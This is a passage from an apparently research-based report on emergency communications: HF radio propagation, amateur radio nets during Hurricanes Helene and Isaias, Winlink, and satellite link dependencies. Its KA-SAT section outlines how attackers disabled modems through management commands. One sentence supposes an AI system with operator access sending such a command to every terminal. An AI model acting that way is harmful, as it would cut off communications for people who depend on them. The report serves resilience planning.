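Automatic link establishment (ALE) chooses the frequency for the operator. Each radio holds the same list of channels, spread across the HF range, and scans them several times a minute while idle. At intervals it transmits its own address on each channel, and the other radios score how well they received it. When an operator wants to call a station, the radio picks the channel with the best recent score and sends that station's address. The other radio stops scanning and answers, the first confirms, and both operators hear an alert. If nobody answers, the calling radio tries the next channel.

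SCS sells ALE as an add-on for its modems, which switch from ALE to PACTOR once the two stations have made contact. The operator no longer has to guess the band, which is a great help at a hospital or pumping station where nobody uses HF every day. However, ALE works only if at least one channel on its list is usable. If they are all above the maximum usable frequency at 5 a.m., the radio will scan them without making contact, so whoever draws up the list still has to calculate which frequencies will work.

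In *Improving the performance of low-bandwidth communications networks for disaster zones*, Al-Nuaimi (2022) adapted software for networks of phones so that it could relay text messages automatically by HF radio between Pacific islands. People could then text as usual without learning to use the radio. The problems to fix included slow modems and messages stuck in an endless loop. A village with nobody trained on the radio would be unable to work around such a fault.

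### Flares and geomagnetic storms

A solar flare is an explosion on the Sun. Its X-rays reach the earth in about eight minutes, at the same time as its light, so nobody can see the flare before they arrive. The X-rays add electrons to the D layer on the sunlit side of the earth, which makes the layer absorb far more of the signal. Lower frequencies fade most and recover last. Space Weather Services says most fade-outs last about 20 minutes, but a few last for hours. Radio paths entirely in darkness are unaffected.

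In September 2017, several large solar flares struck while Hurricanes Irma and Jose were devastating the Caribbean and people there needed HF for emergency messages. *High Frequency Communications Response to Solar Activity in September 2017* (Frissell, Vega and colleagues, 2019) tracked the effects using two volunteer networks of automatic receivers. The receivers logged 12,824 signals worldwide in the 15 minutes before the largest flare on 6 September, and fewer than 2,300 in the 15 minutes after. Signals began to return within 15 minutes in the United States, where the Sun was just rising, but only after about an hour in Europe, where it was near midday.

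The same region of the Sun also threw out a cloud of charged particles, which reached the earth the next day and set off a geomagnetic storm, a disturbance of the earth's magnetic field. Such a storm can raise the F layer's critical frequency for several hours, but then often lowers it for days. Contacts on 14 MHz failed first, followed by those on 7 MHz, starting around midday UTC on 8 September. Frissell and colleagues found that the storm and further solar activity reduced the usable range of HF for 12 to 15 days. They counted hobbyists' signals rather than lost emergency messages, but emergency signals travel through the same ionosphere.

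The operator should try a higher frequency during a solar flare, which raises the lowest usable frequency, and a lower one during a geomagnetic storm, which reduces the maximum. If the two limits cross, no frequency works, and the operator has to wait or use another link. Near the poles, protons from some flares can cause heavy absorption of HF signals for up to ten days, which makes HF a poor choice as the only backup for Arctic communities.

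### The declining solar cycle and Hurricane Isaias

The Sun's output also rises and falls over about 11 years, and the electron density of the F layer rises and falls with it. The current cycle is well past its peak. Jspace News' *Sunspot counts show the Sun's cycle past its 2024 peak* (2026) reported that US forecasters' smoothed sunspot number fell from 153.6 in October 2024 to 91.7 in April 2026. The preliminary count for October 2026 alone was 61.7. The forecasters predict that the international count, a somewhat different measure, will fall to about 8 by December 2030.

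Planners who tested their links in 2024 should therefore test them again. The highest HF bands will open less often, though lower bands remain useful, and some paths will need frequencies that are not on the old list. A late October 2026 bulletin from ARRL, the American amateur radio association, passed on a forecast of fewer long-distance contacts near 25 and 28 MHz but excellent ones at night from 3.5 to 10 MHz (ARRL, 2026).

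Operators can add a second band when propagation on the first is poor, as the Hurricane Watch Net did for Hurricane Isaias in October 2026. A radio net is a group of stations that share a frequency under a controller. As the storm approached the Gulf Coast, this net prepared to collect weather reports from amateur stations for the National Hurricane Center. Its manager said propagation on the 20-metre band, around 14 MHz, had been poor in recent days. According to ARRL's *Radio Amateurs Prepare for Hurricane Isaias* (2026), the net therefore opened on both 14.325 and 7.268 MHz on the morning of 9 October, when Isaias was a Category 3 hurricane.

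A later ARRL bulletin (2026) describes a fairly long period of low solar radio output that began on 17 September and made shortwave conditions worse than usual for the season. Output had recovered by 13 October, after the storm.

One band was probably not enough because the skip zone, the area that a signal passes over before returning to earth, depends on frequency. Assuming a critical frequency of 7 MHz, which is plausible but was not measured, a 14.325 MHz signal would have first returned to earth a little over 1,000 kilometres away. The Hurricane Center's station in Miami would therefore have missed reports from Pensacola, about 850 kilometres away in the threatened part of Florida. On 7.268 MHz, the skip zone would have ended less than 200 kilometres out. The higher band would still have been useful for reaching distant stations, which could relay messages, because its signals would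 have suffered less from daytime absorption.

State emergency teams had an even wider choice of frequencies, with a published list that ran from 3.75 to 21.36 MHz, and operators were to pick from it according to conditions. However, ARRL's *Florida Hams Provide Communications Support During Hurricane Isaias* (2026) mostly describes volunteers who linked a shelter to an emergency centre and stood by in case other systems failed, so Isaias did not prove that HF was indispensable.

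### Noise, antennas and diagnosis

Radio noise from nearby power lines, computers, welding machines and cheap chargers can make a weak HF signal unreadable. Distant lightning adds noise mostly at lower frequencies, so it most affects the bands that operators need at night and when solar activity is low. A power cut may remove much of the noise from nearby buildings, but a backup generator or solar equipment can produce new noise, so planners should measure noise with the backup power running.

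Antennas also cause problems. Water gets into a connector, a wire falls across a metal roof, or someone installs a vertical whip for a path that needs a steep transmission angle. The radio may still seem to work because it receives strong broadcasts. An operator can diagnose most failures by comparing bands and asking other stations what they hear.

| What the operator notices | Likely cause | What to try |
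| --- | --- | --- |
| Signals fade suddenly by day, low frequencies worst | Solar flare | A higher frequency, then wait 20 minutes |
| Higher bands stay poor for days while lower ones work | Geomagnetic storm | A lower frequency |
| Distant stations are loud but nearer ones are silent | Skip zone | A lower frequency |
| Noise drops when someone switches off the building's power | Local noise | Run on batteries and move the antenna |
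| Signals are weak on every band, but a neighbour's are not | Antenna or cable | Inspect the connectors and try a spare wire |

Interference that follows a station from one frequency to another is probably deliberate and needs a different response.

### What the Teak and Orange nuclear tests did

A high-altitude nuclear explosion can disturb the ionosphere more severely than most flares. In August 1958, the United States exploded two megaton-range bombs over Johnston Island, about 1,300 kilometres from Honolulu. Teak exploded on 1 August at a height of 77 kilometres, and Orange on 12 August at 43 kilometres. *United States High-Altitude Test Experiences* (Hoerlin, 1976), a review for the Los Alamos laboratory, collects the unclassified records of how the tests affected radio across the Pacific.

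Johnston Island lost contact for many hours after Teak. Hoerlin, who was there, recalled that one of the first messages the next morning was "Are you still there?" Honolulu had to suspend air travel for many hours because long-wave radio had failed.

The blackout reached Hawaii only after radioactive debris had risen high enough for its gamma rays to reach the D layer above the islands, where they knocked electrons loose and greatly increased absorption. Teak's debris rose to about 500 kilometres in 20 minutes, around the time that Hawaii lost HF. Orange exploded lower and its debris climbed more slowly, so Hawaii's HF blackout began about five hours after that explosion.

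| Where and what | After Teak | After Orange |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ionosonde on Maui, Hawaii | No echoes above 1 MHz from 25 minutes to 3 hours, then again for 15 minutes | No echoes for 2 hours, then a partial to complete blackout for nearly 3 more |
| Japan to Honolulu, 10 MHz | Signal 40 dB weaker for 6 hours | Signal 20 dB weaker, starting after 5 hours |
| Medium-wave broadcasts at Rarotonga, Cook Islands | No reception at night for about 5 days | No reception for a week |

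The complete HF blackouts whose times were recorded lasted for hours, while medium-wave broadcasting, which uses frequencies below HF, took days to recover. Hoerlin reports that weaker disturbances degraded radio service, including HF, over the whole Pacific for many days. Even the path from Japan to San Francisco was affected, although it passes 3,600 kilometres from Johnston Island.

Experts disagreed about the cause. In the abstract of *Ionospheric effects due to nuclear explosions*, a 1959 report for the US National Bureau of Standards, Utlaut attributes only a short period of extra absorption to the D layer. He attributes the longer loss of echoes after Teak to a shortage of electrons in the F layer, and says the similar reaction after Orange did not amount to a blackout. Hoerlin blames mainly the D layer and lists two hours of total blackout after Orange, based on the same ionosonde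 on Maui. An ionosonde shows no echo whether the signal is absorbed or the F layer is depleted, so its record alone may not identify the cause. The cause matters to an operator because absorption calls for a higher frequency and a depleted F layer for a lower one.

Other observations support trying higher frequencies. After the Orange test, stations in Rarotonga and Hawaii made the first recorded two-way contacts between the two places on 50 MHz, in the VHF range, over a path of about 5,000 kilometres in darkness. BBC broadcasts between about 21 and 26 MHz were also stronger near Wellington, New Zealand, at various times after the two tests.

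Modern data modes might have kept some of the weakened links open. On the Japan to Honolulu path after Teak, a signal normally 20 dB above the noise would have fallen to 20 dB below it, which is too weak for voice but just strong enough for JS8Call. No mode would have helped where the signal disappeared altogether.

A later American test over Johnston Island, Starfish in July 1962, cut radio between Australia and North America for about five hours, according to The Press' *Long Radio Blackout* (1962). Each of these tests was a single explosion, and a series could restart the blackout before the ionosphere recovered. A planner who takes the threat seriously should give each site written instructions for at least a day without contact and a schedule for calling on every band, including 28 and 50 MHz. The plan should also include spare radios in protected storage, since the explosion's electromagnetic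 pulse may damage equipment in use.

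## Organizing amateur radio operators into a message service

An HF radio needs a capable operator at each end, and few hospitals, utilities or county governments employ one. Amateur operators, or hams, already own stations and use them as a hobby. *Hurricane Helene in the North Carolina Mountains* (Gold, 2024) puts the number of hams in the United States at about 750,000.

American applicants earn a licence by passing a written test on radio rules, safety and basic electronics. Licences last ten years, so the total includes people who no longer have a working radio. The entry-level licence does not allow voice on the 3.5 and 7 MHz bands, which the water utility would need for its 400-kilometre path. A planner counting local volunteers should ask who has a working station, which licence they hold and whether the station can run without mains power. Amateur rules also bar operators from handling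 their employer's routine business, so the utility could not send its daily reports this way in normal times.

### How a net moves a message

If 30 operators transmit at once, their signals interfere and nobody can make out the messages. Operators therefore organize into a net, in which each station checks in with a controller, called net control, says what messages it has and waits its turn. American amateurs sort messages into four classes, which net control handles in this order: emergency messages, which concern life and death; priority messages, which are urgent or have a time limit; welfare messages, which ask after someone in a disaster area or report that someone there is safe; and routine messages, which are everything else.

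Suppose Ruth Hall lives in a valley in Yancey County, North Carolina, and a flood has cut off her phone service and washed out the only bridge. A neighbour with a handheld VHF radio writes her message on a standard form.

| Field | Entry | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number | 6 | Lets other stations refer to the message |
| Precedence | Welfare | Sets its place in the queue |
| Station of origin | The neighbour's call sign | Shows where to send a reply |
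| Check | 14 | Gives the number of words in the text |
| Place, time and date | Yancey County, 15:10, 29 September | Shows how old the news is |
| Addressee | Missing persons desk, state emergency operations centre | Tells the last operator whom to find |
| Text | Ruth Hall and three neighbours safe at church. Bridge gone. Food for three days. | |

The message then travels to the state capital, Raleigh, about 330 kilometres away:

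1. The neighbour climbs until his radio can reach a repeater, a station on high ground that receives weak signals and retransmits them at higher power. He tells net control that he has one welfare message.
2. When its turn comes, net control names a station outside the disaster area that can reach Raleigh. The neighbour dictates the message to that station at writing speed.
3. The receiving operator counts the words. If she has 13 and the form says 14, she asks for a repeat. Once the count matches, she confirms receipt and becomes responsible for the message.
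4. She sends it by HF voice or data to an amateur at the state centre.
5. That amateur logs the time and gives the form to the missing persons desk.

With its address and other fields, the message is about 40 words long and takes almost two and a half minutes to dictate at the pace assumed in the traffic budget. The net can therefore move about 25 such messages an hour at best, so the last of 60 callers would wait well over two hours. If one of Ruth's neighbours needed insulin, the operator should send that request as a separate message with a higher precedence.

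The fifth step can help search crews as well as comfort relatives. *Hurricane Helene After Action Review*, a consultants' report for the state by Sutton and Arzamarski, describes search crews who checked the same homes three or four times because agencies had no shared list of missing people. If a message let agencies take Ruth's name off such a list, a crew could be free to look for someone else.

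### A seat in the emergency centre

The last step works only if officials have agreed to let an amateur into the building. Many emergency managers have been reluctant to use volunteers from ARES, the emergency service sponsored by the amateur association ARRL. NCARRL's *ARES and AUXCOMM in North Carolina*, which comes from the amateurs' own leaders in the state, attributes this reluctance to the groups' having little training and no regular contact with the managers. In 2010 the state told the amateurs to adopt the command system that fire and police services use or lose their place in its emergency plan. They adopted it, although ARRL's headquarters insisted that ARES would not make training in it mandatory.

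North Carolina now trains its volunteers through AUXCOMM, a federal scheme for auxiliary communicators. More than 900 amateurs there have completed four free online courses, and about 200 have also taken a 20-hour class. By April 2025, just over 100 were working towards full credentials, which require them to use the state's emergency radio system, pass email over HF radio and enter requests in the state centre's software.

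Gold, president of Raleigh's amateur radio club, wants the government to involve more hams and require less training. Both sides have a point, because some posts need more training than others. An operator in the state centre who can't use its software will delay everyone. Ruth's neighbour needs only a charged radio, the right frequency and some practice with the form. A planner who demands the same certificates from him may end up with no operator in the valley.

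### Winlink with and without the internet

Winlink, the amateurs' radio email system, can replace dictation in the fourth step. The user writes an email on a laptop, and a modem sends it by radio to a gateway, usually another volunteer's station with an internet connection. The gateway normally passes the message straight to Winlink's central servers, which deliver it to an ordinary email address or hold it for another Winlink user.

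This arrangement suits a regional disaster because an HF signal can carry the message from a valley without internet to a gateway hundreds of kilometres away that is still online. But if the internet fails everywhere, or an intruder shuts down the central servers, the normal route stops working even if every radio still works.

For such an outage, some gateways belong to a voluntary Hybrid Network, in which they store messages themselves and forward them to one another by HF. Copying every message to every gateway would clog the channels, so each recipient chooses two pickup stations, or three for an emergency agency. Users must choose these stations at least 24 hours before they can receive messages this way, according to Winlink's instructions, so an agency needs to do so before the internet fails.

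The Amateur Radio Safety Foundation (2016), Winlink's parent body, reported that most messages in a radio-only test arrived within three minutes and that the test found no major problems. The developers ran this trial themselves with a limited number of stations, so it is weak evidence of how the network would handle a national outage. According to the radio blog gadgeteer.co.za, local VHF gateways reject all messages by default when the internet is down, so their owners have to configure them for radio-only use beforehand. Two Winlink users within radio range can also connect directly, without a gateway. Amateur rules ban messages that hide their meaning, so none of these routes is private.

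### SHARES

A hospital or utility that needs to send its own business messages by HF radio can consider SHARES, the Shared Resources programme, which is separate from the amateur service. CISA's *SHARES FAQs* describes a voluntary network of HF stations belonging to government, infrastructure companies and disaster organizations. Members use radios they already own to pass emergency messages for one another, and the programme provides channels for different agencies to talk to each other. The federal communications centre at the Department of Homeland Security runs it, according to CISA's *SHARES Program Information*.

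The programme's status in late 2026 is not entirely clear. CISA's *SHARES HF Working Group* lists monthly meetings and groups for Winlink, JS8 and automatic link establishment, but gives no date. In April 2025, North Carolina still required its credentialed amateurs to send Winlink messages to the state centre over SHARES channels. Before including SHARES in a plan, a planner should call the programme office to ask whether it is accepting members, and find out which nearby stations have an operator on duty at night.

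Winlink serves both amateurs and SHARES users. An agency that lists amateur Winlink as its third link and SHARES Winlink as its fourth may therefore be relying on the same central servers for both, unless it has set up radio-only pickup for each.

### What Hurricane Helene destroyed

Hurricane Helene reached the mountains of western North Carolina on 27 September 2024 and dropped up to 30 inches of rain. The next day, 74.3% of cell sites in a 21-county reporting area were out of service, according to the FCC's *Communications Status Report for Areas Impacted by Hurricane Helene* (2024). By the morning of 29 September, 66.4% were still out, or 1,034 of 1,556 sites. Of these, 509 had lost their backhaul, 493 had lost power and only five were damaged. Better batteries would have helped a great deal in the Iberian blackout, but after Helene they could have kept fewer than half of the failed sites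 in service.

Hauser, the state's communications coordinator, wrote in Domestic Preparedness that the storm destroyed more than 1,700 miles of fibre and cut off 19 counties. Connelly, Farmer and Spasovska (2025) report in *The Role of Radio and Ham Radio When Everything Else Fails* that all three of the region's main fibre lines were damaged or destroyed.

North Carolina's 911 network diverted calls from 19 emergency centres to 23 others. On 27 September it handled 20,400 calls, nearly seven times as many as on the same day in 2023, according to the North Carolina 911 Board's *Hurricane Helene, September 2024 After Action Report* (2025). The Board gives itself the top rating in all four areas it assessed and says that every call was answered if the caller could get a dial tone, which leaves out everyone whose phone was dead. Madison County's centre could not receive 911 calls for nearly a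 month, and a centre over 225 miles away answered them.

Staff at the distant centres often tried to pass callers' details back over VIPER, the state's radio network for police, fire and other emergency services. Hemphill (2024), in *Helene Response*, a blog post for the state's public safety department, says VIPER stayed online throughout despite damage to several towers. But the 911 Board says heavy traffic at times made it largely unusable, and Sutton and Arzamarski heard from county managers who waited more than an hour to get a message through. Both accounts can be true, since a network can be online but have no free channels. The state also handed out more than 900 extra VIPER radios, which gave more responders access but probably lengthened the wait.

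### What the amateurs did

Mount Mitchell, the highest peak in North Carolina, has an amateur repeater that transmits on 145.19 MHz. It stands about 1,750 metres above the cities to the east, so by the line-of-sight formula it can reach a handheld radio there at up to 175 kilometres, which is far enough to cover Charlotte, about 140 kilometres away. Gold reports that this was the only local repeater to keep working, and that amateurs used it throughout the emergency.

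On the Saturday morning, Dan Gitro asked over the radio from Mooresville, outside the disaster area, whether anybody needed anything. Dozens of people were waiting to call out, he said in This Week in Amateur Radio's *How old tech is being used to remotely help* (2024). He served as net control on the repeater for days, and other operators started an HF net on 7.232 MHz. These nets had no apparent link to any formal emergency group, according to Ham Radio Now's *The Ad Hoc Helene Nets* (2024). Its hosts doubted that anyone could deliver the many inquiries coming from outside the area.

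ARES and AUXCOMM volunteers ran an official HF net, on which they asked for reports on conditions from every affected county and relayed them to the state centre. They received few because so few amateurs in the disaster zone had working stations. The volunteers were not allowed to help search for people, so they told callers to phone the 211 helpline, where Gold gave up after 15 minutes on hold. The net could have relayed Ruth's news that the bridge was gone, but it probably had nowhere to send her name. It did not run on the Sunday.

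The firmest evidence that amateurs helped comes from Hauser, who wrote that command centres received requests for help by amateur radio, among other means. In an interview with the North Carolina Department of Public Safety, he said that trained volunteers had worked in the state centre, in regional centres and in the field. He was in a position to know, though he is an amateur operator himself and gave no count of messages or rescues. The 911 Board's report never mentions amateurs, and the communications findings in Sutton and Arzamarski's review cover VIPER, satellite phones and Starlink but not volunteers. These omissions mean that nobody has independently checked the value of amateur traffic, but they don't show that it was useless, because neither review set out to measure it.

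Individual accounts show that amateur radio operators can help check on people, but unsuccessful inquiries are rarely written about. Gold says operators on an improvised HF net took on 12 inquiries about missing people and found all 12 safe, partly by searching online. *Radio Active*, from the Asheville community college A-B Tech, describes a man who asked over the radio whether anyone in the town of Marshall could check on his elderly mother. The operator who answered lived across the street from her.

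ARRL makes the broadest claims and gives the least detail. Its *Ham Radio Serving Southeast US Recovery Efforts* (2024) reports significant use of Winlink but gives no message count. It also credits a 2023 rule change with making Winlink available immediately, but the old rule restricted only the faster modems, so amateurs could have used Winlink without the change, though more slowly.

### Have satellites made volunteers marginal?

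Sceptics can point to what responders asked for after Helene. One participant in the state's review called Starlink, the satellite internet service, "a home run", and Hemphill reports that 24 counties received Starlink kits. The 911 Board's plans include backup mobile links, push-to-talk radios on FirstNet (a mobile network for emergency services) and possibly satellite devices for every centre, but no role for volunteers. Olson says in *In the path of Hurricane Helene* that agencies in Tennessee and North Carolina relied on FirstNet during the storm, though he works for the authority that oversees the network.

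However, satellite equipment took days to reach some counties, and people are trapped in the first days. Volunteers with radios are useful before the equipment arrives because some already live there. On the first day of the storm, someone brought two amateur radios to a group of broadcast stations in Asheville and taught the staff to use them. Connelly and colleagues report that the staff could then alert responders to places that needed help. An engineer later reconnected the stations with a Starlink terminal.

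A second reason is the people who listen to the repeaters. Thomas Witherspoon, an amateur in Buncombe County, had internet at home after the storm but used the Mount Mitchell repeater to ask the local fire department for supplies. Chainsaw chains, coffee and other essentials arrived the next day. "Who would you email for that?" he asked, according to DCReport. A listener on the repeater knew which department to call. A satellite terminal does not come with such a listener, although an agency could provide one by publishing an address and paying someone to monitor it.

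Florida's volunteers served mainly as a backup during Hurricane Isaias, which gives the sceptics more support. Hauser himself rejects the amateurs' slogan "when all else fails" because he wants trained volunteers to work alongside other communicators from the start.

An agency with tested satellite terminals already in place can reasonably treat volunteers as a supplement. An agency that expects terminals to arrive after the disaster should not, and neither should a village at the end of a mountain road. Neither storm involved an intruder controlling the satellite company or the mobile networks. In that case, the amateurs' voice links would matter more because they don't pass through any company's servers, but Winlink in its normal mode would offer much less protection.

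### Where the service is weakest

Volunteers are scarce where disasters isolate people most. NCARRL's list of local coordinators from September 2025, a year after Helene, is blank for eight of the 21 counties in the FCC's reporting area, including Mitchell and Yancey, where at least 80% of cell sites had been out. A blank may mean only that nobody updated the list, but a planner should assume the post is vacant until someone there answers a radio call.

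Age makes the shortage worse. Clubs often complain that their members are getting older, and many of the most experienced operators are retired. An older operator who can run a net from home may be unable to carry batteries up a washed-out road. Published American licence records do not include ages, so nobody can say exactly how fast the pool is shrinking.

According to This Week in Amateur Radio, some amateurs gave their radios to relief volunteers during Helene so the volunteers could pass on wellness checks. One operator set up a shared frequency and a calling schedule for a mostly unlicensed group, then wrote instructions in case someone pressed the wrong button. The instructions were sensible, but novices are slow. Experienced operators also make mistakes, as the false report about France during the Iberian blackout showed, so net control should record whether a caller saw something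 or only heard about it.

Repeaters are also a weakness, because the high sites that give them their range expose them to wind and make them hard to refuel. Gusts on Mount Mitchell reached 92 knots (170 kilometres an hour), according to the 911 Board. Its repeater survived, but one on Viking Mountain in Tennessee, which also covers much of the disaster area, went off the air until volunteers delivered donated batteries. Every group should therefore agree on a frequency for direct contact between radios and choose people on ridges who can relay messages manually.

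An agency that has never practised with its volunteers will discover most of these problems during the disaster. Sutton and Arzamarski recommend that local managers practise running all their functions for up to 72 hours without any communications. Amateurs could join on the second day. The agency would give one of them a message like Ruth's at an outlying fire station, ban phones and the internet, and measure how long the message takes to reach the right desk in the capital.

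## What satellite links depend on

A satellite terminal works without a tower or cable nearby, which made it valuable in North Carolina after Hurricane Helene. But the company carrying its messages still needs staff, working computers and working gateways, which are ground stations that pass traffic between the satellites and the internet or phone network.

### Three routes for one report

Suppose the water utility's pumping station has lost its phone and internet service, and an engineer there has to send the 500-character report to headquarters.

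A geostationary satellite circles 35,786 kilometres above the equator at the same rate as the earth turns, so a user can point a dish at one fixed spot. The satellite typically amplifies the signal and sends it down to a gateway, which may be in another country. The operator's computers then check the user's account and pass the message to the internet. A request and its reply travel the distance between the ground and the satellite four times in total. At the speed of light, this takes at least 4 × 35,786 / 300,000 seconds, or 477 milliseconds (Hernández and Reviriego, 2026, *A Brief Overview of Non-Terrestrial Networks (Updated 2026)*). The delay hardly matters for email, but it tends to make callers talk over each other.

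Starlink, the largest low-orbit broadband network, had more than 11,000 satellites in October 2026. Each passes out of range within minutes, so a user's dish keeps switching to another. A message goes from the dish to a satellite, down to a ground station, then by fibre to a point of presence, where Starlink's network joins the internet. *Software-Defined Internet Integration of Satellite Networks (SDISN)* (Menth, Flüchter and Haala, 2026) reports measurements with a median round-trip time of 40 to 50 milliseconds. The measurements also show that Starlink assigns each dish to a point of presence, which the customer cannot choose. The one in Sofia serves users in 29 regions across Europe, Asia and Africa. Even if a team's headquarters has its own Starlink dish on the next street, a message to it has to travel through a point of presence, possibly in another country.

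Iridium, an older service for handheld satellite phones and small messaging devices, has 66 working satellites that relay traffic to one another. The engineer stands outdoors and types the report as four texts, which the satellites pass along until one of the satellites can reach a gateway. Many people can now also send texts by satellite from an ordinary phone.

| | Geostationary dish | Starlink dish | Iridium handset | Ordinary phone by satellite |
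| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Round-trip delay | At least 477 ms | 40 to 50 ms | Often a second or more | Over 900 ms in some tests |
| Speed | Often tens of megabits per second | 134 megabits per second down, 19 up | 2,400 bits per second | About 3 megabits per second, shared |
| Power | 30 to 60 watts | 25 to 100 watts, by model | A few watts, from its battery | The phone's battery |
| Cost | Hundreds of dollars, plus a subscription | Hundreds of dollars, plus a subscription | About $1,000, plus airtime | $10 a month at T-Mobile |
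| Needed on the ground | Gateway and account servers | Ground station, point of presence, account servers and central controller | Gateway and account servers | Ground station and the mobile operator's core network |

The power figures and equipment prices are rough, so a planner should measure actual power use and get price quotes. A 75-watt dish would drain a typical car battery in about eight hours. The Starlink speeds are American medians from late 2025, measured by users of Ookla's speed test and reported in Fierce Network's *Starlink broadband speeds increase in 2025, but they’re still not great*. SpaceX, which owns Starlink, reports a higher download speed of 225 megabits per second for March 2026. Even at the lower speeds, the three-megabyte photograph that would take 33 hours to send by slow HF data takes just over a second.

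### Texts from an ordinary phone

Starlink Mobile puts the electronics of a 4G base station on a satellite. A phone connects to it much as it would to a tower, using frequencies that belong to a partner such as T-Mobile in the United States or Rogers in Canada. *Direct-to-Cell* (Garcia-Cabeza, Albert-Smet and colleagues, 2025) estimates that each beam could deliver about 3 megabits per second outdoors. A beam from directly overhead covers roughly 1,100 square kilometres. If 1,000 people in that area used it at once, each would get about 3,000 bits per second. That is plenty for texts, but a photograph could take more than two hours to send.

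Tests of satellite texting have had mixed results. RootMetrics engineers driving through northern New York in late 2025 succeeded in 143 of 238 attempts to text by satellite, and the successful texts took an average of 1 minute 17 seconds, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Ookla* (2026). The moving car probably made the results worse. In an earlier test, described in Signals Research Group's *T-Mobile’s satellite messaging put to the test*, texts often arrived about as quickly as they do over cell towers.

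Even stationary phones have trouble staying connected to satellites. Chen, Rochman and colleagues (*Analysis of the Effect of Doppler on Direct-to-Cell*, 2026) left phones at fixed sites on a university campus and recorded 894 changes from one satellite cell to another. In 72% of these changes, the phone lost its link before connecting to the next cell, and only 11% were clean handovers. The phones stayed on each cell for an average of 23 seconds. These interruptions would disrupt calls, although texts can wait until the phone reconnects.

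The service needs a clear view of the sky, so someone trapped indoors probably can't use it. The mobile operator also has to enable it on the phone, and the rules for emergencies vary. According to *What is Starlink Mobile and do you need a new phone* (Triggs, 2026), T-Mobile accepts satellite texts to 911, but O2 in Britain accepts them to 999 only from people who have registered beforehand.

Triggs also notes that phones switch to the satellite only when they are out of range of every ordinary tower. Satellite links are therefore useful when a storm or blackout knocks out the towers. Garcia-Cabeza and colleagues found phones connecting by satellite in hurricane-hit southeastern states in late 2024 and during the California wildfires of January 2025, though their data don't show whether calls for help were delivered. Satellite texting would have helped much less in the Rogers outage of 2022,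 because most phones stayed connected to the company's towers. Even a phone that reached a satellite would probably have needed Rogers's failed core network to deliver the text. The same problem would probably arise if an intruder switched off a mobile operator's core network.

### What links between satellites remove

A satellite that cannot pass traffic to its neighbours can serve a customer only while it is within range of both the customer and a gateway. If it orbits at 550 kilometres and has to be at least 25 degrees above the horizon for each, the customer and gateway can be no more than about 1,900 kilometres apart. Starlink's satellites have laser links, so the customer and gateway do not need to be in the same satellite's coverage area, as *Unveiling TCP BBR Dominance in Starlink Internet* (2026) explains. This allows ships in mid-ocean, or a country that has lost all its gateways,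 to stay connected.

The message still has to come down to one of Starlink's ground stations. Starlink has more than 100 of them, according to *Starfield* (2026), so the network can probably survive losing several. It may have no backup for the system that directs traffic. Menth and colleagues describe studies in which Starlink connections worldwide reset at the same moment every 15 seconds, which suggests central control. A SpaceX patent describes a controller that sends out its schedule five to ten minutes in advance. If the real network works this way, satellites and dishes could run out of instructions within ten minutes of losing the controller. SpaceX keeps the details secret, so outsiders don't know whether the network has a backup mode.

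Many terminals also use GPS or a similar system to find their own position and correct for the satellite's motion. Hernández and Reviriego list reliable operation without satellite positioning as an open problem. Jamming GPS might therefore disrupt both the satellite link and the clocks of nearby cell towers.

Menth and colleagues propose a network that could keep sensitive traffic in space until it reaches the recipient's own dish, so that it avoids untrusted cables and gateways. The network would still need a controller to update the routes, and it is a design rather than a service anyone can buy.

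### The attack on KA-SAT

On 24 February 2022, the morning Russia invaded Ukraine, an attacker disabled tens of thousands of modems that used KA-SAT, a geostationary satellite serving Europe. The satellite itself was unharmed. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), published by the American company that owned the satellite, gives the main steps:

1. The attacker got in through a misconfigured VPN appliance, a device for remote access, and reached the trusted network that staff used for management.
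2. The attacker moved from there to the section used to operate the satellite service.
3. At about 03:02 UTC, modems in Ukraine began sending floods of malicious traffic, which made it hard for other modems to stay connected. As staff forced these modems offline, others took their place.
4. The attacker sent legitimate management commands to a large number of home modems at once. The commands overwrote data in the modems' memory that they needed to join the network.
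5. From about 04:15, large numbers of modems across Europe dropped off the network over 45 minutes and did not try to return.

The attack hit several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. In Germany, the turbine maker Enercon lost remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines, though the turbines kept generating power. A factory reset could repair a modem, but Viasat often found it quicker to send a new one and had shipped nearly 30,000 by the end of March. According to *Defending KA-SAT*, a DEF CON talk summary, the company later said that it took up to 36 hours to discover the overwritten memory and that attacks on the network continued for many more weeks.

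Accounts of the harm in Ukraine differ. Viasat says the attack did not affect the government customers it managed directly, but in press reports listed on *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, a page by the NATO-accredited research centre CCDCOE, a Ukrainian official described a "huge loss in communications". Ukrainian agencies may have been using ordinary broadband subscriptions, which would explain the difference. The page also lists reports that American officials attributed the hack to the Russian military.

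Encrypting the radio link would not have stopped the attack, because the commands came from the operator's own management system. An AI system with the same access could send such a command to every terminal the operator manages. A spare modem left unplugged would probably have been unaffected, because only online modems could receive the command. But an unplugged modem misses software updates and may have to download one before it works. A planner can keep one spare switched off and connect it briefly every month or two to update and test it.

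### Radiation, solar storms and weapons

In July 1962, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton nuclear bomb 400 kilometres up in a test called Starfish Prime. The explosion cut radio across the Pacific for hours and harmed satellites for months. Of the 24 satellites that were in orbit at the time or launched in the following weeks, at least eight were damaged, according to *Collateral Damage to Satellites from an EMP Attack* (Conrad, Gurtman and colleagues, 2010).

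The explosion released high-energy electrons, which the Earth's magnetic field trapped, and satellites flew through them repeatedly. The solar cells on one satellite, Transit 4B, lost 22% of their current in 20 days, and the satellite failed four days later. Telstar, which relayed television across the Atlantic, launched the day after the test. Radiation gradually ruined transistors in its command system, which failed completely the following February.

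Conrad and colleagues also modelled 21 possible nuclear explosions and concluded that satellites in low orbit were at serious risk, while only the largest explosions, of around 10 megatons, threatened GPS or geostationary satellites. They warn that such predictions could be wrong by a factor of 10 or even 100, and their study predates Starlink. Still, it suggests that Starlink and Iridium could deteriorate together even though different companies run them. Because this kind of damage builds up over weeks, satellites might still carry messages during the first hours, when HF is blacked out, but only if terminals and gateways survived the electromagnetic pulse. Even then, the disturbed ionosphere might break up the signal.

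Solar storms are a more frequent danger, including to geostationary satellites. Charged particles can build up static electricity on a spacecraft, which can damage the electronics when it discharges. Two Canadian satellites, Anik E-1 and E-2, lost the control circuits that kept their antennas pointing at the earth, which interrupted telephone service, cable television and the news feed to hundreds of daily newspapers. A storm can also heat and expand the upper atmosphere, which increases drag on satellites in low orbit. SpaceX lost up to 40 newly launched Starlink satellites this way in February 2022.

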